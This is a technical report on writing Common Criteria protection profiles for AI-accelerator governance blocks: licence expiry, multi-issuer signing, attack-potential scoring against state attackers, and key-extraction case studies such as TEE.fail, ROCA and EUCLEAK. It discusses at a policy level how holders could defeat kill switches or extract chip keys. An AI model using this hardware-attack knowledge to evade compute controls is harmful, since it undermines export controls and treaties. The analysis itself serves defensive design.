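| T.Refusal | As the issuer, withholds a licence that the holder is entitled to | O.Several_Signatures, and O.Orderly_Stop: give the holder time to save work | FRU_FLT.1, extended component |

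FPT_RPL.1, which covers replayed messages, suits licensing because the block itself has to reject an old licence, though it was little help with location checks. FRU_RSA.1 sets resource quotas, but it is worded for resources shared among users, so evaluators might prefer an extended component. FMT_SAE.1 covers permissions that expire at a set time. It depends on reliable time stamps, so it would suit only a chip with a trustworthy clock.

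O.Default_Off affects how the switch works. If the switch waits for a "stop" command, the holder can defeat it by cutting one wire. If the compute units instead run only while the block sends a "run" signal, cutting the wire stops them, and the holder would have to imitate the signal to keep them running. Imitating the signal is harder if it changes constantly.

A clock-cycle counter resists T.Stopped_Clock if it shares a clock with the compute units, because slowing the clock also slows the work. If the clocks are separate, the holder might stop the counter while the compute units keep running. Petrie suggests taking several readings and discarding the rest of the allowance if they disagree, but an honest holder with a faulty counter would also lose the rest of its allowance.

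The issuer can counter T.Old_Firmware by refusing to renew a licence when the signed request shows an outdated firmware version. Location checks and metering offer no such remedy. But the power to refuse renewal also lets the issuer force an update on the holder, so licensing makes the earlier threat T.Hostile_Update more serious.

### Stolen keys and abusive refusal

Anyone who steals an issuer's key can license every chip that trusts it, without attacking any hardware. In the firmware design, the chip maker could replace the matching public key through an update, though smugglers would avoid installing the update. In the embedded blocks, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

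Destroying every copy of the key would also be serious, because no chip could then get another licence and all of them would eventually stop. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each one gives a thief another target.

The profile could instead require several issuers to sign each licence. With three issuers, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop a chip |
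|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

Suppose two rival states and a neutral one issue the licences. If all three must sign, either rival can shut down the other's data centres by not replying. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory as an open problem for schemes of this kind. If any two signatures are enough, one unresponsive issuer can't cause a shutdown alone, and the neutral state decides when the rivals disagree.

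An issuer might refuse licences in a trade dispute, or to help one of the holder's competitors. Petrie wants to prevent anyone from using the security blocks against legitimate users, but treats who decides on licences as out of scope. A chip can't determine whether a refusal is fair, so the profile would need objectives for the environment, such as requiring issuers to publish their grounds for refusal, give notice and answer requests by a deadline.

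Another objective could bar the chip maker from issuing licences. Petrie argues in a 2024 paper that chip makers have a conflict of interest, since refusing licences could bring them bad publicity. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept a single authority with that much leverage.

### How long should a licence last?

Suppose a holder diverts 10,000 chips on the first day of a licence and runs them until it expires. For licences of 90 and seven days, the loss is:

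10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

10,000 × 24 × 7 = 1.68 million chip-hours

If the chips average 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in the metering example, the longer licence allows about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU AI Act's threshold for a single model. The shorter licence allows about 2.4 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the threshold.

Shorter licences must be renewed more often. A fleet of 10,000 chips needs about 40,000 renewals a year with 90-day licences and 520,000 with seven-day ones. Shorter licences also make outages more disruptive. If expiry dates are evenly spread and holders renew only at the last moment, a three-day network failure would stop about 330 chips with 90-day licences and about 4,300 with seven-day ones.

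Holders can avoid most of these stoppages by renewing early. A chip that renews a seven-day licence every day always has at least six days left, so a three-day failure wouldn't stop it. Daily renewal would take 3.65 million renewals a year, which software could handle. The new allowance must replace the old one, or a holder could build up months of permission in advance. In the embedded blocks, each licence adds to the allowance, so the issuer would have to limit how often it signs licences.

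More renewals also mean more data leaving the data centre. Petrie estimates that the embedded blocks would send about 10 kB of random numbers per renewal, which may worry operators who isolate their data centres from outside networks. A request from the single block in the running example could be a few hundred bytes.

These losses also depend on the allowance surviving the move. In both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses its allowance when someone unplugs it, so a smuggled chip would need another licence on arrival. The firmware design offers less protection against smuggling because the holder might have stored unused licences on the chip. With the embedded blocks, the full 21.6 million chip-hours would be at risk only if the chips changed hands while still running, as when a government seizes a data centre. But honest holders couldn't restart after a power cut until the issuer replied.

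### The meaning of "secure state"

FPT_FLS.1 requires a product to preserve a secure state when any of the failures listed by the profile's author occurs. Common Criteria defines a secure state as one in which the product's security data are consistent and the product continues to enforce its requirements correctly. A bank card that stops working can meet this definition. Whether an accelerator that stops working also meets it depends on whose needs the author has written into the requirements.

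The verifier considers a chip without a valid licence secure when it stops working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise proposes that a chip make itself inoperable if it can't confirm that it is authorised. The holder counts continued operation as part of security, because a sudden stop could interrupt customers' services and destroy unsaved work.

The profile can't make an exception only for innocent causes of a missing licence. The chip receives no licence whether the cause is a broken cable, an unfair refusal or a smuggler's shielded warehouse. A smuggler can therefore use any allowance the profile makes for an honest holder during an outage.

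The licence check is working as intended when a licence expires, so expiry is also not a failure in the sense of FPT_FLS.1. The profile would be clearer if it used FPT_FLS.1 for faults in the block, such as a failed self-test, and a separate requirement for expiry. The author then has several options for what the chip should do on expiry.

A **grace period** lets the chip keep running for a while after its licence expires. Three extra days would let a smuggler use a seven-day licence for ten days, raising the loss from 1.68 million to 2.4 million chip-hours. An honest holder could get most of the same benefit by renewing early. A one-hour grace period would be enough to save most work and would add only 10,000 chip-hours to the loss.

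**Reduced speed** keeps the chip usable for basic tasks. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, under which unlicensed GPUs would run at 1% of their normal performance. The 10,000 diverted chips would then do as much work as 100 licensed ones, or 216,000 chip-hours over 90 days, and could continue indefinitely. At 10% speed, they would do as much work every ten weeks as they could at full speed before a seven-day licence expired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that Intel's customers can already buy licences to unlock certain chip features.

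The block could also slow only the links between chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but not easily train a large model together. This would harm honest holders less, but Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. As these methods improved, the verifier would give up more by choosing this milder block.

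If several issuers must agree, the chip can have a strict secure state and still be less exposed to one hostile issuer. Under the two-of-three rule, the verifier can no longer stop chips on its own, and the holder is still exposed if two issuers act together against it.

Legislation could restrict the choice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he planned a bill requiring chips to pass a licence check before they could connect. Reuters reported an earlier plan of his to stop unlicensed chips from booting. Unlike a chip that can't boot, one that can't connect might still compute on its own.

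An illustrative draft could combine a short grace period with reduced speed:

- **Expiry:** when the allowance reaches zero, the product shall let the compute units run for one more hour, then limit them to 1% of full speed until it accepts a new licence.
- **Failure (FPT_FLS.1):** if a self-test fails, the counters disagree or the random number generator stops working, the product shall apply the same limit and let the holder retrieve its data.
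- **Valid licence:** while an allowance remains and the product detects no failure, no message from outside shall slow or stop the compute units.

The one-hour rule could draw on FRU_FLT.1, which requires chosen functions to keep working during chosen failures, if the author lists loss of contact with the issuer as one of those failures. The failure rule would burden honest holders, because a fault in a small block would disable an expensive accelerator until someone repaired it. Under the last rule, the issuer could decline to renew a licence but not cut it short, so an issuer that discovered a diversion on Monday might have to wait until the following Monday for the chips to slow down.

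## Setting the assurance level against a state attacker

Location checks, usage reports and licence requests all depend on a holder being unable to copy the governance block's identity key. No chip can make copying impossible, so a profile's author has to specify how much effort copying must take by choosing a vulnerability analysis component. The secure integrated circuit profile requires the highest component, AVA_VAN.5, which covers attackers with high attack potential, but a state may exceed that level.

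### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) scores the difficulty of an attack on five factors: the time, expertise, knowledge of the product's design, equipment, and window of opportunity it requires. The window of opportunity covers both access to the product and the number of samples. Evaluators add up the points for each attack that works, and the product fails if any total is too low for the component the profile requires.

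ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes separate guides to scoring attack potential for two kinds of hardware. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) covers chips such as those in passports and bank cards. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers devices with a protective casing, such as tachographs and payment terminals.

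Both guides divide an attack into two phases and add together the points for each phase. Identification is the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another sample. ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this by following a script.

| Factor | General methodology | Smartcard guide (identification / exploitation) | Security box guide (identification / exploitation) |
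|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–19 | 0–6 / 0–10 | 0–5 / 0–7 |
| Expertise | 0–8 | 0–7 / 0–6 | 0–5 / 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0–11 | 0–9 / 0–5 | 0–3 / 0–4 |
| Samples | Part of window of opportunity | 0–3 / 0–6 | 1–4 / 1–4, multiplied by up to 5 |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | Not scored | 0–4 / 0–5 |
| Equipment | 0–9 | 0–7 / 0–8 | 0–7 / 0–8 |
| Special test samples | Not scored | 0–9 / none | Not scored |

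The special test samples are chips with some protections switched off, or with secrets the evaluators already know. They save time in the laboratory, and the points reflect how hard it would be for a real attacker to get one.

The total for the easiest successful attack shows which attackers the product can resist:

| Product resists attackers with | General methodology | Smartcard guide | Security box guide |
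|---|---|---|---|
| No rated potential | 0–9 | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic potential | 10–13 | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-basic potential | 14–19 | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate potential | 20–24 | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High potential (AVA_VAN.5) | 25 or more | 31 or more | 35 or more |

Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for particular technologies. The February 2025 versions of the two ENISA guides were not yet legally binding. But GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and their software, listed the same smartcard thresholds in May 2026. An author should ask the certification body which version applies.

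### Which guide suits an accelerator?

The security box guide distinguishes attacks on a whole device in its casing, on the circuit board inside, and on the interior of a chip. It would suit a FlexHEG enclosure well. But in the running example the identity key is inside the die, where the smartcard guide makes finer distinctions. For instance, the smartcard guide rates a high-end ion beam as bespoke equipment and a low-end one as specialised, while the security box guide rates all ion beam systems as specialised.

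The two guides differ most in how they score samples. If an attacker needs 20 accelerators to devise an attack, the smartcard guide gives 1 point. The security box guide gives 4 points for a fully operational device and multiplies them by 5 for more than ten devices. The total is 20 points, over half of what AVA_VAN.5 requires. A holder with 10,000 accelerators can easily spare 20, so the security box guide would make the attack look much harder than it is. Its scoring might be reasonable for payment terminals, since ENISA expects most attacks on them to need only one or two samples for identification.

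The smartcard guide is therefore the better choice for the key. For attacks on the board, such as tampering with the memory chip that stores the usage total, the security box guide may suit better. Its parent document, SOG-IS's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), has annexes on tachographs and smart meters, whose holders, like the AI chip's holder, may want low readings.

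### Scoring the recovery of one key

Suppose a holder's laboratory wants the identity key of one particular accelerator and has no design documents. It spends three months and 20 other accelerators working out how the block stores the key and how to read it. Reading the key from the chosen accelerator then takes three weeks. Under the smartcard guide, the score would be:

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
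|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months | 5 | Three weeks | 6 |
| Expertise | Experts in two different fields | 7 | One expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public information | 0 | Public information | 0 |
| Samples | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 5 | Bespoke | 6 |
| Special test samples | None | 0 | Not allowed | – |
| **Total** | | **18** | | **16** |

The total is 34, three points above the AVA_VAN.5 threshold, so the chip would pass if evaluators found no easier attack. The general methodology gives a similar result. Time adds 13 points, expertise 8 and equipment 7, for a total of 28 against a threshold of 25. Access adds no points under this methodology because the holder owns the accelerators.

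A product can pass even if the attack succeeds, as in this example, where the laboratory gets the key. Common Criteria calls such a weakness a residual vulnerability and doesn't let it prevent certification, because only an attacker with more than the required attack potential could exploit it.

The three-point margin could disappear without any change to the chip. ENISA uses purchase price as the main guide to equipment ratings. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, €10,000 to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. If the second-hand price of the necessary tools fell below €200,000, equipment might score 7 points instead of 11. The total would then drop to 30, and the chip would fail.

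A shared key would make a much bigger difference. ENISA generally gives no exploitation points if, during identification, the attacker found a master key common to all the chips. Without those points, the example scores only 18, and the chip resists only attackers with basic potential.

### No component above "high"

According to Common Criteria, an author can choose a component by scoring every attack that the product must withstand and taking the highest total. A state might spend more than six months (19 points), employ several kinds of expert (8), obtain critical design information (11) and use several bespoke tools (9). These add up to 47 points, even if access adds none. The methodology classes 25 points or more as "beyond high", but no component requires resistance to attacks in that range.

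The points also stop rising once an attack takes enough time or money. In the smartcard guide, a five-month project and a five-year project can both get 6 points for identification time, and a single €300,000 machine gets the same rating as a €30 million one. A chip is rated resistant to "high" attack potential whether an attack on it scores 31 or 60, so the certificate alone doesn't show a verifier whether a state would need $1 million or $1 billion to break it.

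Evaluators also have limited time to look for very difficult attacks. ENISA expects AVA_VAN.5 testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, depending on its complexity. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification scheme, explains that evaluators typically don't recognise vulnerabilities that require very high attack potential, so they need to report residual vulnerabilities only in the category just above the one they tested. If an evaluation report lists none, the evaluators may have lacked the time or equipment to find them.

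### What a state can do that a card thief can't

A state can spend years on an attack. ENISA suggests that an attack on a card is generally no longer practical if it takes more than three to five years, because issuers normally replace cards within that time. Operators may also replace accelerators after a few years, but a state could reuse much of what it learned from one generation if the next had a similar governance block.

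A state can also afford to destroy more chips. ENISA considers an attack impractical, and so rates the chip's resistance as high, if identification needs 2,000 samples. The threshold is lower for small production runs, such as 1,025 samples for a run of 20,000 chips. At an invented price of $30,000 per accelerator, 1,025 samples would cost about $31 million, which is far too much for most thieves but might be acceptable to a state that wanted to defeat an export control or a treaty.

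Access to design data may cause the greatest strain. The state could have the block's full design because a spy copied it, or because one of the chip maker's contractors is under the state's jurisdiction. It might then identify the attack in three weeks (3 points), with one kind of expert (5), a handful of accelerators (0) and bespoke equipment (5). With the 16 points for exploitation, the total is 29, below the AVA_VAN.5 threshold.

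The evaluators, though, would add 6 points for critical design information, on the grounds that an attacker would have to get past the developer's security to obtain it, bringing this route's score to 35. The route without the design would still be rated as easier, at 34, and the chip would pass. An open-source design, such as FlexHEG's, would earn no points for secrecy.

### The cost of breaking a whole fleet

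An attack potential score covers one analysis and one further chip. A state that wants to hide 10,000 accelerators has to repeat the second step 10,000 times, unless the analysis reveals something that all of them share. Suppose the analysis costs $5 million and reading each key costs another $20,000. If every accelerator has its own key, the total is:

$5 million + (10,000 × $20,000) = $205 million, or $20,500 a chip

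If the whole class shares one secret, the state needs only the analysis:

$5 million ÷ 10,000 = $500 a chip

The gap depends on the size of the fleet.

| Accelerators | Cost per chip with separate keys | Cost per chip with a shared secret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,500 | $500 |
| 100,000 | $20,050 | $50 |

Separate keys make little difference for a small fleet, where most of the cost is in the analysis, but for a large fleet the cost of each extra key matters most. If a smuggler could sell a diverted accelerator for $15,000 above the official price, a shared secret would make the attack very profitable from 1,000 accelerators upwards. Separate keys would make it unprofitable at every fleet size in the table, although a state might pay the higher cost anyway.

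Separate keys also slow the attacker down. At three weeks a key, a laboratory with 100 workstations would need 300 weeks, or nearly six years, to read 10,000 keys. The state could buy more workstations, but it would also need people who could operate them.

The accelerator's survival also matters, because a holder that destroys the die to get its key can answer location checks but has no accelerator to run elsewhere. If half of all attempts destroy a $30,000 accelerator, each success takes two attempts and one lost accelerator, at a cost of $70,000. The total for 10,000 successes then rises to $705 million. A designer could therefore add a good deal of protection by placing the key where a probe is likely to ruin the compute units.

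All these figures apply only if someone has to open every chip. If a firmware flaw let the holder read keys through an ordinary connection, each extra key would cost almost nothing, and separate keys would offer little more protection than a shared secret.

### Comparison with RAND's attacker categories

RAND researchers have proposed a scale that continues well into the range where Common Criteria has only one label. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues divide attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC), from amateurs at OC1 to the most capable states at OC5. The upper three are roughly as follows:

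| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

With the invented costs above, an OC4 attacker could afford the $5 million analysis, but an OC3 attacker couldn't. If the accelerators shared a secret, that analysis would let the OC4 attacker break the whole fleet. If they had separate keys, the same attacker could afford the analysis and at most 250 keys, and only an OC5 attacker could pay the full $205 million. AVA_VAN.5 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

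The comparison is loose, because RAND's categories describe theft of model weights from a company that is trying to keep the attacker out. The holder of an accelerator doesn't need to break in or avoid guards, so its money goes further. Still, a profile that named OC4 or OC5 would describe the intended attacker more clearly than one that used only the word "high".

### Recent attacks on data-centre attestation

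Ordinary server processors already produce attestations, which are signed statements that let a distant customer check what is running. A trusted execution environment signs them. This is a protected part of the processor, meant to keep programs and data safe even from someone who controls the server's software. Recent attacks show that this protection can depend heavily on who holds the machine.

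Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke this protection in *TEE.fail* by connecting a device between a server processor and its DDR5 memory. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted and up to date. With this key, they could sign false reports for unprotected programs. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

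Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads outside the protected environment while passing the check. They didn't report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. This attack is close to the threat T.Split_Identity in the location package, because the hardware that supplied the attestation was not the hardware that ran the workloads.

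The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Under ENISA's price bands, the lower price would move the equipment from specialised to standard and take four points off the score. A four-point loss would make the chip in the scored example fail.

Neither processor maker treated the result as a flaw to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise maintains the position on physical attacks that Intel had already taken on WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

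The companies' position makes sense if a friendly operator guards the server, but Chuang and colleagues found that many customers use these processors so that they don't have to trust the operator. A verifier that relied on the same attestations from a hostile data centre would make the same mistake of depending on security that assumes a friendly operator.

Chuang and colleagues report that some affected services now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors from an approved list. Location verification for AI chips can't use the first check, because the verifier needs the attestation to establish where the chip is.

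In the running example, the identity key never leaves the die, so a device on the memory connection shouldn't reveal it directly. But the usage total travels to the memory chip on the board, so evaluators should assume that any holder can afford a device that reads and alters data on that connection.

### Options for the draft

A governance profile should still require AVA_VAN.5, because a lower level would allow attacks that a well-equipped company could carry out. The profile's author can then add requirements for what AVA_VAN.5 doesn't measure.

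The cheapest addition is a ban on shared secrets. The location package already requires each block to generate its own identity key, but a chip may contain other secrets that an attacker could use to defeat the block, such as a key for decrypting firmware or a password for the factory's test mode. The rule might read: "No secret recovered from one accelerator shall help an attacker to imitate another accelerator or recover its identity key." Evaluators could check this against the design documents, and it would prevent the $500 case unless the holder found a flaw common to all the chips.

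Replacing keys regularly could make slow attacks useless. Common Criteria gives the example of a key that changes every week, which leaves no window of opportunity for an attack that takes two weeks. A governance block could generate a new key each week and sign the new public key with the old private one, so a laboratory that needed three weeks to extract a key would get an expired one. However, an accelerator that had been in storage for a month would have to be registered again, and an attacker who could read the key repeatedly without damaging the chip would not be stopped for long.

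Tamper evidence, which FPT_PHP.1 requires, is more useful against an attack on a fleet than against an attack on one chip. Suppose a holder has opened 500 of its 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors who can recognise the damage examine 60 at random. The chance that none of the 60 had been opened is about 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. This protection works only if inspectors can get into the building. The smartcard guide also doesn't score the risk of detection, so tamper evidence earns no points under it and the profile's author has to require it separately.

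An author could also state the attacker's resources and set a minimum cost. Common Criteria allows a profile to specify individual factors instead of a general label, and even to quantify motivation. An illustrative version might be:

- **Attacker:** the holder has the complete design, 100 specialists, two years and 1,000 accelerators to destroy.
- **Cost floor:** recovering the identity keys of 10,000 working accelerators shall cost this attacker at least $200 million at 2026 prices.

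A verifier could compare this figure with what a holder would gain by cheating, but couldn't do that with a score of 34. However, no laboratory can spend millions of dollars to test the claim, so evaluators would have to extrapolate from a few samples. The estimate could also go out of date quickly, as the fall from $170,000 to under $1,000 shows, so the profile would need to require a new one every year or two.

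The strongest option is an extended assurance requirement, which changes what the evaluators have to do. The author would also have to write a method for it, because the common methodology covers only standard components. The requirement might contain three rules:

- The evaluators shall have the complete design and shall give no points for knowledge of it.
- They shall spend at least 12 person-months attacking the product.
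- They shall estimate the cost of recovering 1, 100 and 10,000 identity keys, and explain how they reached each figure.

Twelve person-months is four times the effort that ENISA expects for a new chip. The evaluation would be more expensive, but the added cost would be small when spread over 100,000 accelerators. A state could still spend far more, so the evaluators' estimates would be upper limits on the true cost of an attack.

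The rule on design knowledge would have the most immediate effect. The chip in the scored example would now get 29 points, from the attack route that uses the design, and would fail by two points. Its vendor could recover them by making each key take more than a month to read instead of three weeks, which would also slow an attack on the rest of the fleet.

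## Having the profile evaluated, and what evaluation leaves unchecked

Once a governance profile has its threats, requirements and assurance level, its sponsor can pay a laboratory to evaluate it. The evaluators check only the document, against the APE class of assurance requirements, and don't test any chips. *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria evaluation methodology, sets the same checks for every profile, whatever assurance level it requires. Evaluators therefore don't have to examine a profile that requires AVA_VAN.5 any more closely than one that requires AVA_VAN.1.

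### The six checks

The tachograph's vehicle unit profile passed six APE components in its first version, according to BSI's *Digital Tachograph* (2017).

| Component | What the evaluators check | The vehicle unit profile |
|---|---|---|
| APE_INT.1, introduction | The profile has a unique name and version, and describes the type of product and any other equipment it needs | The unit records driver activities and needs a motion sensor |
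| APE_CCL.1, conformance claims | The profile states which edition of the standard it follows, whether it has extended components, and how closely vendors must conform | Version 3.1, extended functional requirements, standard assurance requirements, strict conformance |
| APE_SPD.1, security problem | Every threat has an attacker, an asset and a harmful action, and the policies and assumptions are clear | All three parts are present |
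| APE_OBJ.2, objectives | The objectives would counter every threat, enforce every policy and uphold every assumption | Separate objectives for the unit and its environment |
| APE_ECD.1, extended components | Each one is necessary, testable and in the style of the catalogue | Some new functional requirements |
| APE_REQ.2, requirements | The requirements would meet every objective for the product and don't conflict | For example, the unit must detect attempts to manipulate its memory |

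An author has to justify each link between a threat and its objectives. Where the two match closely, "Security Objective X directly counters Threat Y" is enough. The author also has to explain the choice of assurance level. Any coherent explanation meets the Common Criteria requirement unless it has an obvious inconsistency, such as assuming very capable attackers but requiring only a weak vulnerability analysis.

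The check on requirements is stricter about blanks. If the profile leaves a blank for the vendor to fill in, the objective must hold whatever the vendor enters. In the location package, if the objective required an answer within 0.1 ms, the requirement could not leave the reply time blank. But O.Timed_Reply requires only an answer "within a fixed time", which even 50 ms would satisfy. An author should therefore put the number in the objective as well.

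An extended assurance requirement, like the one proposed for state attackers, needs more preparation because the author must supply instructions that evaluators can follow without subjective judgement. Evaluators can easily confirm that they spent 12 person-months on attacks. Estimating the cost of recovering 10,000 keys takes much more judgement, so the author would have to specify how to calculate it.

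### What the certificate tells a reader

T-Systems GEI, a German laboratory, finished evaluating the vehicle unit profile on 12 May 2017, and BSI certified it a week later. BSI published a pass verdict and the list of components, but the evaluators' report is confidential, so readers can't find out how the evaluators judged any particular assumption. BSI states that the certificate is not an endorsement of the profile.

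Even published reports can be inconsistent. BSI's *Digital Tachograph* (2017), the report for the external satellite receiver, describes the assurance requirements as extended on its certificate page but as entirely standard in its main text. A vendor would have to check the profile itself to see which is correct.

Other governments in the international recognition arrangement accept certificates for profiles, but for most products only up to EAL2. A treaty partner might therefore recognise the governance profile's certificate and still have to decide for itself whether to trust a certified accelerator.

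### A profile with the wrong adversary can pass

Evaluators take the security problem as given and check whether the rest of the profile would solve it. Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) states in a note that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the quality of the security problem definition, and refers authors to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 15446, for guidance on deriving that definition.

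Suppose the attacker in a governance profile is a burglar who breaks into the data centre to steal model weights. The author gives the burglar moderate attack potential, chooses the matching AVA_VAN.4 and traces every threat to objectives and requirements. This profile could pass all six checks even though the holder, who has the most to gain from cheating, appears nowhere in it. An author may even omit threats and derive every objective from policies and assumptions, which leaves the profile with no adversary.

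The verifier should therefore review the security problem before the laboratory sees the draft. Eurosmart and four chip makers wrote the 2014 secure integrated circuit profile, and the laboratory Brightsight evaluated it, according to BSI's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages Version 1.0* (2014). If accelerator makers and a laboratory produced a governance profile the same way, nobody involved would have the verifier's reasons to worry about the holder.

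### A draft with four defects

The following draft for the meter in the running example has four deliberate defects. The attacker is the holder, who has high attack potential, and the draft requires AVA_VAN.5.

- T.Alter, the main threat: the holder opens the accelerator and changes the counters or their wiring to lower the total.
- T.Rollback: the holder restores an older total from the memory chip on the board.
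- T.False_Report: the holder alters a report or submits one from another month.
- P.Count, a policy: every operation that the compute units complete shall increase the total.
- A.Site, an assumption: the accelerator stays in a guarded room, where nobody opens or alters it.

The author traces these entries to objectives in one table and the product's objectives to requirements in another.

| Threat, policy or assumption | Objective |
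|---|---|
| T.Alter | O.Resist: resist changes to the counters and their wiring |
| T.Rollback | None |
| T.False_Report | O.Reading: sign each total with the verifier's new random number |
| P.Count | O.Count: count all completed operations |
| A.Site | OE.Guards: guards keep everyone away from the accelerator's hardware |

| Objective for the product | Requirement |
|---|---|
| O.Resist | FPT_PHP.3, resistance to physical attack |
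| O.Reading | None |
| O.Count | Extended component: "The total shall be sufficiently accurate under normal workloads" |

Evaluators would be bound to catch three of the defects. The one they could miss, A.Site, does the most harm.

T.Rollback has no objective and O.Reading has no requirement. Both gaps are visible in the tables, and the methodology prescribes a fail verdict for each. The author could fix the second gap by adding FCS_COP.1, which covers signatures. If the author instead filled the cell with an unsuitable requirement, such as one for keeping an event log, the evaluators would have to notice that it doesn't produce a signature.

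An author could also fill the first gap badly, by adding an environment objective that the holder not restore old data. Evaluators judge objectives by what would happen if they were achieved, and the threat would disappear if the holder obeyed. The product's guidance must reflect the environment's objectives, so the manual would have to ask the holder not to restore old data. This would complete the table, though a careful evaluator might object.

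The third defect is in the accuracy requirement. Its row is complete, but evaluators must check that every extended component is measurable, and "sufficiently" and "normal" have no agreed values. The earlier limit of 0.1% for any workload of at least ten minutes would make the requirement measurable. Common Criteria applies the measurability test only to extended components. If an author filled a blank in a standard component such as FPT_PHP.3 with "sophisticated tampering", evaluators would mainly check whether the profile defined the term.

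A.Site also has a complete row. The check on assumptions requires only enough detail for buyers to judge whether their own sites match. But because of A.Site, a laboratory that later tested a chip could disregard any attack that involves opening the accelerator. A.Site also contradicts T.Alter, since the holder employs the guards. An alert evaluator may well point this out, but no check specifically requires a fail verdict for it. The author could also remove the contradiction by deleting T.Alter, which would make the profile worse but help it pass.

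Evaluators do have to check for this defect if the profile claims conformance to another profile, because the rule that stops vendors from assuming away a threat then also applies to the profile's author. A.Site should fail this check if the governance profile claimed conformance to Eurosmart's secure subsystem profile, which lists physical manipulation as a threat. This is a good reason to claim conformance, although evaluators may question whether the governance block is isolated enough.

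### Two flaws in certified Infineon chips

Evaluators can miss a flaw in a product even when the profile lists the right threats. In 2017 researchers disclosed that an Infineon cryptographic library generated RSA keys so weak that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one without touching the chip.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) traces this flaw, known as ROCA, through certification documents. It identifies two certificates for vulnerable Infineon chips, both from 2012, and more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those two. The flaw went unnoticed for about five years after the two evaluations.

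Estonia's identity card also had the flaw. It was not among the hundred because it used the same library on a different certified chip. On 20 June 2017 an Austrian e-health provider sent EU member states a warning that named two affected card products and their vendor but did not mention Infineon. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting.

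In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's library. The duration of one step in producing a signature varied slightly with secret data. With a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements close to the chip, an attacker could recover the signing key and clone a YubiKey, a hardware token for logging in to accounts. The attack requires physical access and expensive equipment, and an accelerator's holder may well have both.

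NinjaLab reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations. These evaluations were at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs (the security chips in computers) and AVA_VAN.5 for other products, according to a passage from Roche's paper that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024). The affected products also went through just under 30 certificate maintenances.

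The secure integrated circuit profile covers this kind of attack under T.Leak-Inherent, so the testing was at fault, not the list of threats. A similar flaw in a governance block would invalidate the earlier estimate that a laboratory with 100 workstations needs nearly six years to read 10,000 keys. If each key took an hour, including preparation, the same laboratory would finish in 100 hours.

According to Roche's *EUCLEAK*, NinjaLab had already cloned Google's Titan login key in 2021 by attacking its NXP chip, a type last certified in 2015. There appears to be no newer public case on the scale of the Infineon flaws. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group took on a request in late 2024 to reproduce the EUCLEAK attack.

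### What certificate data show

Janovsky and colleagues also compared 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. Leaving out smartcards, they found known vulnerabilities in 362 certified products. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, and the rest were already public.

The true number of affected products is probably higher, because the researchers could match only 13% of the certificates to a product in the database, and smartcard makers rarely report flaws there. The search linked 16 certified smartcards to ROCA, although a hundred or more certificates refer to the vulnerable chips.

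Products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a rank correlation of −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1), but almost as many of them (−0.02). For the vulnerability analysis component alone, the correlations were −0.34 for severity and −0.08 for the number of vulnerabilities. These correlations don't show that stricter evaluation caused the lower severity. They are also weak evidence about AVA_VAN.5 chips, because many of those chips are in the smartcards that the study left out.

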